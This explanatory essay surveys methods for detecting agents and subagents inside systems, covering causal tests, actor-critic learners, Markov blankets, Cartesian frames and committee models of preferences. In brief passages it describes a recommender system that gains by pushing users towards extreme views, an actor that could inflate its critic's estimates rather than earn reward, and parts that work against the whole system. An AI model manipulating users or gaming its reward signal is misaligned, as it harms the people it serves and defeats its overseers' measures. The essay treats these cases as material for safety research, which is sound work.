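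The amount of computation needed is another obstacle. In the comments on *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), a forum post that summarises the paper, Kenton guesses that it grows with the square of the number of variables. That is about right for the number of pairs of variables, but the number of ways to set the other variables grows exponentially. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replies that it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist, because the main value of the work is conceptual. That is fair if the aim is to check a diagram of a system whose design is known, but it is less help to someone with an unfamiliar circuit and no diagram.

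### One learner as two agents

The *actor-critic* design, which is common in reinforcement learning, shows why the diagram matters. The actor chooses an action, A. The critic supplies Q, a list that gives an estimated reward for every possible action. The action affects the state of the environment, S, and the state determines the reward, R. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it chose,

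Y = Q(A).

The critic's utility is

W = −(R − Y)²,

which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

Suppose an animal-like learner has two actions and gets a reward of 1 or 0. The reward is 1 with probability 0.9 when the learner is near food and with probability 0.1 when it isn't. Action 0 takes it near food with probability 0.2, and action 1 with probability 0.7. The expected rewards are therefore 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1. An accurate critic outputs these values, and the actor chooses action 1.

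Now the food moves, and action 1 leads to it only 10% of the time. The expected reward of action 1 drops to 0.18. If an experimenter holds the critic's estimates at their old values, the actor still chooses action 1, because its utility depends only on those estimates. If the experimenter lets the critic update, the estimate for action 1 falls to 0.18 and the actor switches to action 0.

An arrow runs from the mechanism of the state to the critic's policy, but none runs from it to the actor's policy. The actor responds to the environment only through the critic. One terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of Y to the actor's policy and another from the mechanism of W to the critic's policy. No terminal arrow connects the two pairs, so there are two agents under the test.

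A diagram that shows the critic as the system's only agent, and the actor as machinery, leads to a wrong conclusion about what the system is trying to influence. Researchers identify what an agent has an incentive to control by looking for variables on a path from its decision to its utility. In this diagram, the critic's estimates affect its utility only through Y. The state and the reward are not on that path, so the analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence them. But it is, since a learner of this kind gets to food by changing where it is. Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to distrust such analyses. The diagram is wrong because it treats the actor's policy as fixed, when that policy changes with the critic's.

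Kenton and colleagues found a similar gap in a proposal for safer recommender systems. A system that is scored on clicks may push people towards extreme views, because their clicks are then easier to predict. The proposal was to score the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that changing the real user would not raise its score. But if engineers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. This gives the recommender an incentive to influence people, even though the user model has no goal.

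In the actor-critic system, the critic gains from predicting the reward, whether it is high or low, and the actor gains when the critic's estimates are high. Neither has reward as its utility, so recognising both agents doesn't by itself explain why the system pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest a coarser model that contains only the action, the state and the reward. Its one agent chooses the action to maximise the reward, and so has a reason to influence the state.

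They gave no argument for treating this as a model of the same system. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that it is one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a coarse model as valid if it gives the same results as the detailed model after every corresponding change to the mechanisms. An accurate critic's estimate for each action equals that action's expected reward, so choosing the action with the highest estimate means choosing the one with the highest expected reward, however the environment changes. In the example, the coarse model also switches from action 1 to action 0 when the food moves.

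The proof assumes that the critic is right about every action, including those the actor never takes. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because it penalises only errors about the action taken. Suppose the critic wrongly gives action 1 an estimate of 0.1 before the food moves. The actor chooses action 0, for which the critic's estimate is correct, and neither the actor nor the critic can do better by changing its policy alone. The system gets 0.26 on average, while a single agent maximising reward would get 0.66. Real learners usually try some actions at random to avoid getting stuck like this. The coarse model would also fail if the actor found a way to raise the critic's estimates directly, since the actor would gain from doing so even if the reward fell.

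### Fixed and trained memories

For a memory store, the test is whether its rule for storing things would change if the rest of the system used its records differently. An ordinary address book keeps every number someone enters. If its owner started using the entries to block people instead of calling them, it would still keep every number, so it isn't an agent.

Suppose instead that a phone can store only one number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the rule for which number to keep, based on whether the owner's calls get through. The owner calls a friend 80% of the time and the office 20% of the time, and can reach only the one whose number is stored. The rule learns to keep the friend's number. Then the owner changes jobs and the proportions reverse. If the friend's number was entered first, a fixed rule of "keep the first number entered" would now let only 20% of calls through, but further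 training switches the learned rule to the office number. If the owner stopped using the stored number, training would no longer adjust the rule to the owner's habits. The trained store and its learning algorithm therefore together form an agent whose utility is successful calls, even though it may be very simple and never plans.

This store's goal is no threat to the owner, who also wants the calls to get through. But engineers might train the store on something easier to measure, such as how often the phone looks up the number it holds. The phone looks up a busy number again each time it retries the call, so a store trained on lookups could come to prefer a number that is always busy. The terminal arrow would then run from the mechanism of the lookup counter, and the test would reveal a goal different from the owner's.

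Evolution can also fit a creature's memory to its task. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated creatures to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each brain had at most eight on-off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes, which could carry information from one moment to the next. All the creatures needed some memory to tell which way a block was moving. Two versions of the task also required them to combine information over several steps, one because it allowed only one sensor and the other because it had four block sizes instead of two.

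After 30,000 generations, the hidden nodes were most densely interconnected in the creatures with one sensor and least densely in those with the easiest task. The one-sensor results cover only the 11 runs out of 50 that reached 80% success. The hidden nodes also made up a larger share of the direct causes of movement in the one-sensor creatures. But no creature could rewire itself during its lifetime, so its memory fails the test unless we count evolution as part of the system. A memory can be a major cause of an action without adapting to what the action achieves. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because Juel and colleagues changed the whole task and the whole brain evolved in response.

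Jørgensen and colleagues prove that parts whose policies never respond to changes elsewhere cannot together form an agent that adapts, provided that the coarse model keeps every distinction between the inputs. Without that condition, a fixed thermostat could seem to adapt. Suppose it heats the room at 15 degrees but not at 17, and an observer records both temperatures as "cold". If the weather changes so that 15 degrees becomes more common, the thermostat will heat more often at temperatures recorded as "cold", although its rule hasn't changed.

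### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat fails the causal test for the same reason as the rock. If someone converts the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the conversion would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes.

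This may seem to credit the thermostat with something that belongs to its designers, and Everitt agrees. In a comment on zac_kenton's post, Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Everitt answers that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, and that the ant's decision is similar. He suggests keeping the term "proper agents" for systems, such as humans, that can adapt without evolution or a designer remaking them.

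In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and which changes it can handle. People can put on a coat as soon as they feel cold, but a species takes many generations to evolve thicker fur. Similarly, the trained address book adapts faster than the creatures' memories, which took generations to change.

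Carey's main objection is that the test requires separating a system's policy from everything else, and nobody has a procedure for doing that in a physical system. For example, if a user tells a language model with frozen weights that the heater now cools the room, the model can start switching it on when the room is hot. Its policy has changed if "policy" means the way it runs the heater after reading the message, but not if it means the fixed function from everything the model has read to what it does. Abel and colleagues make the same point about any policy that responds to its inputs, which one observer can call adaptive and another fixed.

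Everitt replies to Carey that repeated play supplies a natural division. For example, a learner choosing repeatedly between slot machines pulls a lever and gets a payout in each round. Its policy is what it carries into the next round, and what one round's payout can change. This works well for slot machines, but for the language model someone still has to define a round. If each message is a round, the model's policy can adapt during a conversation. If each conversation is a round and the model remembers nothing between conversations, its policy stays the same until someone retrains it. Someone who calls a part adaptive should therefore say over what period. For a part that might work against the whole, the relevant period is the time the rest of the system would take to notice and correct it.

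*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition but also requires that a system be able to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. The trained address book would not qualify unless its rule contained such a representation. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by contrast, defines an agent as any policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs and can achieve a range of goals with a failure rate not too far above the lowest possible. A frozen policy can meet this definition because the criterion is competence.

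### Agents that the test merges or misses

The phone's owner and the store trained on successful calls have the same utility. Terminal arrows run from that utility to both of their policies, so the test counts them as one agent with two decisions. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a human and a robot that both want to satisfy the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The test treats the pair as one agent, even though the robot has to learn those preferences by watching the human, and a single agent would not have to learn its own preferences that way. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it.

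Jørgensen and colleagues show why a shared goal isn't enough to make two agents one. In a choice of the same form as their example, two forwards can both attack on the left, which is worth 1 to each of them, or both attack on the right, which is worth 2. Splitting up is worth nothing. A single agent controlling both players would always choose the right. But if both are on the left, neither gains by switching alone, so two agents with the same utility can get stuck there. If each chose assuming the other would adapt, both would go right, and they could count as one agent.

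A group may also behave approximately like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, then predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with predicting no change at all, the error was 89% lower when the countries adopted the median vote and 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

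The test can also miss an agent completely. Suppose that the address book's utility is the amount of storage space the owner gives it. The numbers it keeps affect the owner's calls but have no direct effect on its space, so the book can get more space only if the owner rewards it for keeping useful numbers. The experimenter holds the owner's policy fixed while testing the book, which removes the book's only reason to adapt. Kenton and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which their procedure wrongly classifies one agent's decision as an ordinary variable. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for dangerous subagents, because they would especially want to find parts that achieve their goals by changing how other parts behave.

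Even when the procedure works as intended, its answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. A factory then builds the thermometer, which may or may not give correct readings.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
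| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three answers make sense, since someone chose a blueprint, and therefore a thermometer, to get correct readings. But taken literally, the answers differ on what that person chose and why. The abstract of the published version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, accordingly says that the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

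In the forum discussion, Kenton expects that merging variables will usually not affect whether a model contains any agent, though it can affect how many. He has no proof, and there must be exceptions, since a model containing only the blueprint would contain no agent. For subagents, the number is what matters. The actor and the critic are two agents in the detailed model and one in the coarse model, and both models are correct. An investigator who records only what an animal does and what it gets can learn that the animal is an agent, but not whether its memory is one too.

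## Drawing the boundary around a part

Before testing the parts of an unfamiliar brain or network, an observer must decide which quantities belong to the same part, and may have only a long record of how those quantities change. Some researchers try to decide this from the statistics of the record. Others have analyzed how one system looks when the boundary is drawn in different places, and they disagree about whether any of these boundaries is the right one.

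### Markov blankets

If a part has a boundary, the outside should affect the inside only through the part's inputs. A *Markov blanket* makes this precise. It is a set of variables such that someone who knows their values can't learn anything more about the inside by looking at the outside, or about the outside by looking at the inside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 as a tool for calculating with probabilities.

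Suppose that food lies on an animal's left or right with equal probability. A smell sensor gets the side right 90% of the time, and a circuit in the brain copies the sensor's reading correctly 80% of the time. If the food is on the left, the circuit indicates "left" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the food is on the right, the probability is 0.26, so knowing where the food is helps to predict the circuit. But once we know that the sensor reads "left", the probability is 0.8 wherever the food is, so the sensor is a Markov blanket between the food and the circuit.

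*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. Between the food and the circuit it is 0.17 bits, and once we know the sensor's reading it is 0. Suppose a little of the smell also reaches the circuit by another route. When the sensor reads "left", the circuit indicates "left" 82% of the time if the food is on the left and 78% of the time if it isn't. The same percentages apply to the right. The sensor no longer separates the food from the circuit perfectly, but less than a thousandth of a bit of information gets past it. All real boundaries leak, so a practical test has to accept leaks below some tolerance, ε.

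The circuit also acts on the world, so its blanket must include its outputs. In a causal network without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes are included because they can be informative about the variable once the effects are known. If either the circuit or the wind can move a lever, someone who sees it move on a still day knows that the circuit moved it. The wind is therefore informative about the circuit, although neither affects the other.

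### Finding agents in unlabelled data

*Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a forum post with code by Gunnar Zarncke, uses blankets to look for agents in a record whose variables have no labels. The program works in five steps:

1. Discard the variables that hardly ever change.
2. Group the others into N clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, with a tolerance of ε.
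4. If the test fails, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Sort each cluster's variables into *sensory* (inputs), *active* (outputs) and *internal*. All other variables are external to that cluster.

Write S, A, I and E for the sensory, active, internal and external variables, and t for the time step. The blanket condition is

P(I_{t+1}, E_{t+1} | I_t, S_t, A_t) = P(I_{t+1} | I_t, S_t, A_t) × P(E_{t+1} | I_t, S_t, A_t).

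In words, someone who knows a part's current internal state, inputs and outputs can't predict its next internal state any better by learning what happens next outside. The condition includes the current internal state because the part may have memory. If the food has stayed in one place for an hour and the circuit stores information from an earlier sniff, the circuit carries information about the food that the latest sensor reading lacks. The sensor reading alone is then no longer a blanket, but the condition still holds because it also takes the circuit's stored information as given.

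Zarncke tested the program on simple simulated controllers that shared an environment. The program needed a lot of data and tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke redesigned the controllers to change more often. When controllers shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly merged them into one agent.

That is a serious problem for anyone looking for subagents, since the parts of an agent interact all the time. Two footballers who keep passing to each other would fail the test as separate clusters. The program would reduce N until they were in the same cluster, and might report only one agent, the team. With a larger tolerance ε, it would stop sooner, while the players were still in separate clusters. Zarncke proposes choosing the ε that gives the best predictions of the internal variables from the external ones. *Identifying Agentic Substructures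 via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, suggests looking for the scale of description at which causes have the most power over their effects. It argues that in systems under selection pressure, this is also the scale at which blankets form.

The program also counted agents as one when they behaved identically. Zarncke's example is a set of solar panels in different places that all respond to the sun in the same way. Their states rise and fall together, so the program puts them in one cluster, even though no panel affects any other. An experimenter could separate them by shading one panel and seeing that the others don't change, but the program only observes.

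For finding an agent's memory, the post proposes a measure that the program doesn't yet include. If m is an internal variable and k is a number of time steps, the measure is

Δ_m(k) = MI(m_{t−k} ; I_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, I_t without m).

This is the mutual information between the value of m some time ago and the part's next internal state, given the current inputs, the current outputs and everything else inside the part. Suppose a phone stores one of two numbers, each half of the time, and keeps it for long periods. If nothing else in the phone reveals which number it holds, the stored number scores nearly 1 bit. If the phone instead replaced the number at every step with an unrelated one, the score would be 0.

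Zarncke warns that a variable may look like a memory just because it changes slowly. The phone's battery charge would score well, because the charge a minute ago predicts the charge a minute from now. The measure also doesn't involve goals, so it can be used to find the address book but can't be used to determine whether the address book is an agent. A similar measure of how well a memory in one agent predicts another agent's actions might pick out the footballer who keeps track of what the coach notices.

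The post describes some of the method's limits. If the record leaves out a common cause of several variables, the program may draw the boundary in the wrong place. The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables, and the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

### Blankets without agents

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* popularized blankets as marks of agency. Roughly, it treats living things as systems that keep reducing the mismatch between their expectations and their inputs. In 2013 Friston simulated a soup of particles, took the eight most closely connected elements as the inside, and traced their causes and effects to find the blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the inside like a cell membrane.

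Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, find this less impressive than it looks. The forces in the simulation acted only at short range, so only nearby particles could affect the inside. Friston also counted the electrochemical forces but not the mechanical ones, without giving a reason.

Their more general objection is that a blanket doesn't determine what is inside it. In one of their examples, a network of 20 variables, choosing one variable as the inside gives a blanket of six others, and choosing one of those six instead gives a different blanket. Every variable has a blanket, so the observer must pick the inside first. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a blanket is a feature of someone's model, and that treating it as a physical boundary requires assumptions beyond the mathematics. Zarncke's program picks the inside automatically, but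 only because Zarncke gave it a clustering rule and a tolerance.

Defenders of the free energy principle have relaxed the requirement. Critics had argued that some interesting systems lack blankets, and that the principle therefore can't describe them. In reply, *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts the logic but rejects a premise, and notes that recent work allows "soft" blankets, which don't seal the system off completely. This makes the principle easier to apply, but having a blanket is then weaker evidence of anything, because more systems will have one.

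A clear boundary is weak evidence of agency, since even a rock's surface separates its inside from its surroundings quite well. Martin Biehl's *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018) defines a thing differently but has the same problem. It requires every part of a thing to make all its other parts more probable. Living organisms meet this requirement, because half an organism is much rarer than a whole one, but Biehl points out that soap bubbles meet it too.

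Other agents have blankets that are hard to find. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) notes that, under the free energy principle, a blanket should exist wherever inside and outside have no direct connection. That expectation comes from networks without loops, but living things are full of loops. The paper gives two standard models of out-of-equilibrium systems in which blankets are hard to obtain.

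Movement causes another difficulty, according to *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, a forum post that credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose that the variables describe what is at each place at each moment, and that an animal will go left or right depending on what it smells. If only the left-hand place counts as inside, the animal will be outside whenever it goes right. If both places count as inside, the inside will always contain some empty ground. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so no choice of places will contain only the animal in both cases.

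John Wentworth replied that the variables needn't describe places. One could be the temperature of the animal's skin, wherever the skin is. The post's author then added a note accepting that the argument had assumed too much, but still worried that such variables may not fit into a causal model, which would leave it unclear what counts as an input or an output. The problem hardly arises for many inner parts, since a brain circuit keeps its place among the other circuits when the animal moves, but it does arise for footballers.

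Biehl describes a related problem that arises when things collide. A method that finds a boundary separately at each moment must match the boundaries over time. If two objects merge and one comes out, the method can't determine whether it is the first, the second, or a new one. To ascribe a goal to a part, one must know that today's actions and yesterday's came from the same part.

### Options without goals

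One can study what follows from drawing the boundary in different places instead of looking for the right one. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a theory that Scott Garrabrant had developed the year before. A *Cartesian frame* is a table. Its rows are the options of whatever we treat as the agent, its columns are the possible states of everything else, and each cell contains the outcome of that row and column. Rows with identical entries count as the same option, and columns with identical entries count as the same state.

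Suppose a forward can shoot or pass, a teammate can run or wait, and the opponents can press or drop back. If the forward and the teammate together are the agent, a table of outcomes has four rows, one for each combination of their choices, and two columns for the opponents' choices. If only the forward is the agent, the same eight outcomes fill a table with two rows and four columns, because the teammate is now part of the environment.

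The first forward is a *subagent* of the pair in the theory's sense. The general definition, called the currying definition, is that one agent is a subagent of another if it takes part in a game whose result is the other's choice. If the part chooses a, the other members choose x, and the outside world is in state f, then the outcome is

w(b(a, x), f),

where b(a, x) is the option that the whole ends up taking, and w(b, f) is the outcome when the whole takes option b and the world is in state f. The whole chooses b and faces f. The part chooses a and faces both x and f.

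The definition also covers someone who has made a commitment. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road, but can't control the weather. If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, the row for that road disappears from the table. The committed driver still chooses which road the original driver takes, in a game with no other players, and is therefore a subagent of the original driver.

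A team member and a committed driver belong under one heading because both have less control than the agent they came from. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* describes the driver as having fewer options and the team member as having less refined ones, since "shoot" leaves open what the teammate does. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of the relation combines these two kinds of reduction. The larger agent first gives up some options, and its members then divide control over the rest. For example, a coach might ban long passes and leave everything else to the players.

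The relation can also run in both directions. Suppose that Alice and Bob must order one dessert between them, and that Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. With Alice as the agent, the table is:

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks cake | cake | cake |
| Alice picks pie | pie | pie |
| Alice lets Bob decide | cake | pie |

When the pair is the agent, the table has only two rows, "cake" and "pie", and one column, because nothing outside the pair affects the result. Alice is a subagent of the pair, since her choice and Bob's together settle what the pair orders. If she commits to not letting Bob decide, her table loses its last row, and its two columns become identical and count as one. This committed Alice has the same table as the pair, so the pair is also a subagent of the original Alice.

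So a whole can be a subagent of one of its own members, which could not happen if the word meant a smaller piece. The relation depends only on what agents can bring about, not on what they want. If Alice tossed a coin instead of asking Bob, the table would be the same, so anyone who calls heads and tails the coin's options must also call the coin a subagent. An address book qualifies in the same way. This sense of "subagent" is therefore much broader than "a part with its own goal." Garrabrant and colleagues say that the theory deals with actions and not preferences, and they leave adding probabilities and utilities to later work.

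Even so, the tables are useful for working out how much a part could do if it had a goal. Alice can guarantee cake, because one of her rows contains only cake. Bob can't guarantee either dessert, because Alice can always overrule him. If she commits to letting him decide, he controls the result completely, although nothing about him has changed.

What counts as an option also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we recorded only whether the pair had dessert, all the entries would be the same and neither member of the pair would have a real choice. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that many frames fit the same set of possible worlds, and that the theory leaves the observer to choose among them.

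### Does agency depend on the frame?

Abel and colleagues believe that this is true of agency in general. In their view, an observer has to make a commitment before applying each of their four conditions for agency, and the four commitments together form a *reference frame*:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a reference point, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
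- a principle for distinguishing meaningful goals from trivial ones
- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

They argue that observers can make each commitment in more than one way, and that the answer can change as a result.

They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can belong with the body, as something to act and feel with, or with the objects around it. They also rely on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), which shows how moving the boundary changes the mathematics of a learning machine. For instance, a program that learns a video game usually shrinks the screen image before processing it further. We can count the shrinking as the program's first step or as the last step in its environment.

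Jiang's simplest example has two equally common situations and only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell the situations apart, and its average reward is 0.5 wherever we draw the boundary. If the step that blurs the situations counts as part of the learner, the action's true value is 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5. If that step counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, the action's value is 0.5, and the theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.5.

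The best policy can change too. Suppose there are two actions, each earning 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The best policy earns 1 on average if the agent can see which situation it is in, but only 0.5 if it receives the blurred version.

Abel and colleagues cite this work as evidence that important quantities depend on the boundary. Some do, but Jiang also identifies things that don't. The average reward of a fixed policy is the same wherever we draw the boundary, and many learning algorithms behave the same too. Jiang also proves a new guarantee that gives 0.5 in the example with either boundary. So even though the boundary is a matter of choice, some of our conclusions about the system don't depend on it.

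Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action by contrasting a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down with a bird that flaps its wings. We could describe falling over as the wall's action, but its source seems to lie in the ball and its operator, whereas the bird's movement comes from the bird. They point out that tracing an action to its source takes a causal model, and that the result depends on the variables in it, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge of their own test. Some models are still worse than others. A model without the wrecking ball can't explain why the wall fell when it did, or why stopping the ball keeps the wall up.

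The familiar argument about goals is that any behaviour fits some goal. On adaptivity, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, and that the important question is what it is adaptive to.

Zadeh's remark can also support the opposite conclusion. "The thermostat is adaptive" may be true in one frame and false in another, while "the thermostat responds to the temperature, but not to a change in what the heater does" is true in both. Once the claim includes the frame, the two observers have nothing left to disagree about. Someone who asks about the person with the stick and someone who asks about the person without it are asking about different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply for the boundary and answer that their case also rests on the other three commitments, but the reply works for those too.

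They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but a choice isn't necessarily arbitrary. Suppose the phone's learning algorithm takes a month to adjust which number it keeps. One observer draws the boundary around the store alone and describes a fixed rule of keeping the friend's number. Another includes the learning algorithm and says that the system "wants the calls to get through". When the owner changes jobs and starts calling the office, the first description is right about the next day but wrong about the next year. The second is right about the next year, and also about the next day if it includes the delay. Which frame is better depends on the question, but for each question the phone's behaviour determines the better frame.

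Abel and colleagues could reply that the question is a commitment too, since someone has to decide what to predict and how accurately. But the owner who wants to know whether calls to the office will get through next year didn't choose that question to favour one frame. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for picking the one that predicts or explains best. They also say that their argument is philosophical and that frames still need a rigorous definition. People who measure different speeds for the same train can convert one measurement into the other, but nobody has worked out such conversions for agency in general. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof about the actor and the critic does so for one case.

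In that case, describing the system as one agent stops working if the actor finds a way to raise the critic's estimates without earning more reward. An observer who worries about parts acting against the whole should therefore try boundaries that divide the system, even if one boundary around everything has predicted well so far. Zarncke considers it more dangerous to overlook an agent than to see one too many. That is a reason to test more candidate parts, but not to require less evidence before calling one an agent.

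## Splitting one set of preferences among several subagents

All of these methods begin with a candidate part, but it might be possible to skip that step. If an agent made up of several agents chooses differently from an agent with a single goal, an observer could detect the subagents by offering the whole agent trades, without looking inside it.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

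The main example in *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) is an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa. It would trade a plain cheese pizza for either, and either for a pizza with both toppings.

If the agent were indifferent between the two pizzas, it would swap for any small bonus. Suppose instead that it keeps its mushroom pizza even when the pepperoni pizza comes with a free drink, which it likes. Then no utility function can represent its preferences. The agent won't give up pepperoni for mushroom, so pepperoni must have at least as much utility as mushroom. It won't give up mushroom for pepperoni and a drink, so mushroom must have at least as much utility as pepperoni and a drink. Together, these imply that pepperoni alone has at least as much utility as pepperoni and a drink, which contradicts the agent's liking for the drink. Preferences with gaps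 like this are *incomplete*. They violate the first von Neumann–Morgenstern condition, that the agent can compare any two options.

Wentworth's alternative is a committee of two that changes pizzas only if neither member objects.

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni lover | Utility for the mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

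The committee gives up cheese for mushroom, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. It won't give up mushroom for pepperoni, because the mushroom lover would go from 1 to 0. If the pepperoni came with the drink, worth 0.1 to each member, the mushroom lover would still object, because they would go from 1 to 0.1.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't form a cycle. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, and it is finite as long as the number of options is. Nobody can exploit such a committee by charging it a little for each trade in a series that ends where it began, because every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off.

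Gaps also appear when preferences depend on history. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The conflict disappears if we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states. Nobody can go directly from one to the other, so the traveller never has to choose between them, which leaves a gap in the traveller's preferences.

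This was the case Wentworth cared about, because financial markets work the same way. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he recalls wanting to model a market as a single expected utility maximiser, which would have made it much easier to predict. He then learned that even an ideal market isn't one. Suppose a bold trader keeps 80% of their money in shares, a cautious trader keeps 20%, and they have $200 between them. If past trading has left the bold trader with $150, together they want $130 of shares. If it has left the cautious trader with $150, they want only $70. Prices and total wealth may be the same in both cases, but the money is divided differently, and neither trader will give any to the other for nothing.

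The general claim that markets have no utility function has less support than this suggests. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* searched the economics literature and found a proof that a market's utility function can't take one restricted form, but no proof that it has none at all.

We already know that a market contains traders. Wentworth extends the idea to people, whose choices also depend on history, and offers it as a theoretical basis for the view that a person consists of competing subagents. One reader objected that people who hold this view mean more than that a person's preferences are incomplete.

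The objection is good. A phone that keeps the first number entered and ignores later ones will keep the friend's number or the office number, whichever was entered first. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants the friend's number and another wants the office number, even though it follows a single rule and has no members.

Even when there are members, we can't tell from the trades what they want. We could replace the two pizza lovers with one who ranks the pizzas, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both, and another who ranks them as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. The new committee would accept and refuse exactly the same trades among the four pizzas, although each member now likes both toppings.

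Wentworth replied that behaviour and inner structure are separate questions, but that evolution connects them. If a mutation changes what the members of a committee want, the result is still a committee, so it still can't be exploited through a cycle of choices. A random change to some other design probably would make it exploitable, so committees should be easier to improve by evolution. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't favour committees of several members over an agent with one utility function. Such an agent is a committee of one, and changing its utility function doesn't make it exploitable in this way either.

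### Contracts that remove the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last, after Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells their discussion. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that members who can make contracts will turn their committee into a single utility maximiser.

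John Wentworth and David Lorell use themselves as the example. They share one pizza, and each can veto any change.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, they could switch from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

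Whether both would agree depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose on 20 evenings out of 100 they have mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, John gains a lot and David loses. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the two draw lots when they sign the contract. Here John could give up his veto for certain, and David could give up his with probability 1/4.

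| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 | 260 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 220 |
| David draws lots (average) | 0 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 280 |

On average, the contract with the draw turns 20 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni pizzas and leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged, so both members expect to gain 20.

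Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. They argue that all such preferences are unstable because contracts like this one can improve them. Other incomplete preferences fit a utility function if the agent needs some small incentive to swap options of equal value. The first pizza example needed the free drink because we could otherwise give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility.

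They also conclude that if a market really has no utility function, its traders are missing out on contracts that would benefit them all, and someone could make money by arranging those contracts.

But the contract has to hold after the draw. Three times out of four, David keeps his veto, and John ends up with 100 anchovy pizzas worth 100 to him, when he could have had 120 without the contract. He would then want his own veto back. Wentworth and Lorell add that the two members may disagree about which offers are likely, and that the value of a mushroom pizza may change if they learn that someone will soon trade sausage for it. Critics also point out that contracts take resources to make, and that members with private information can fail to reach a deal even when one would benefit them both.

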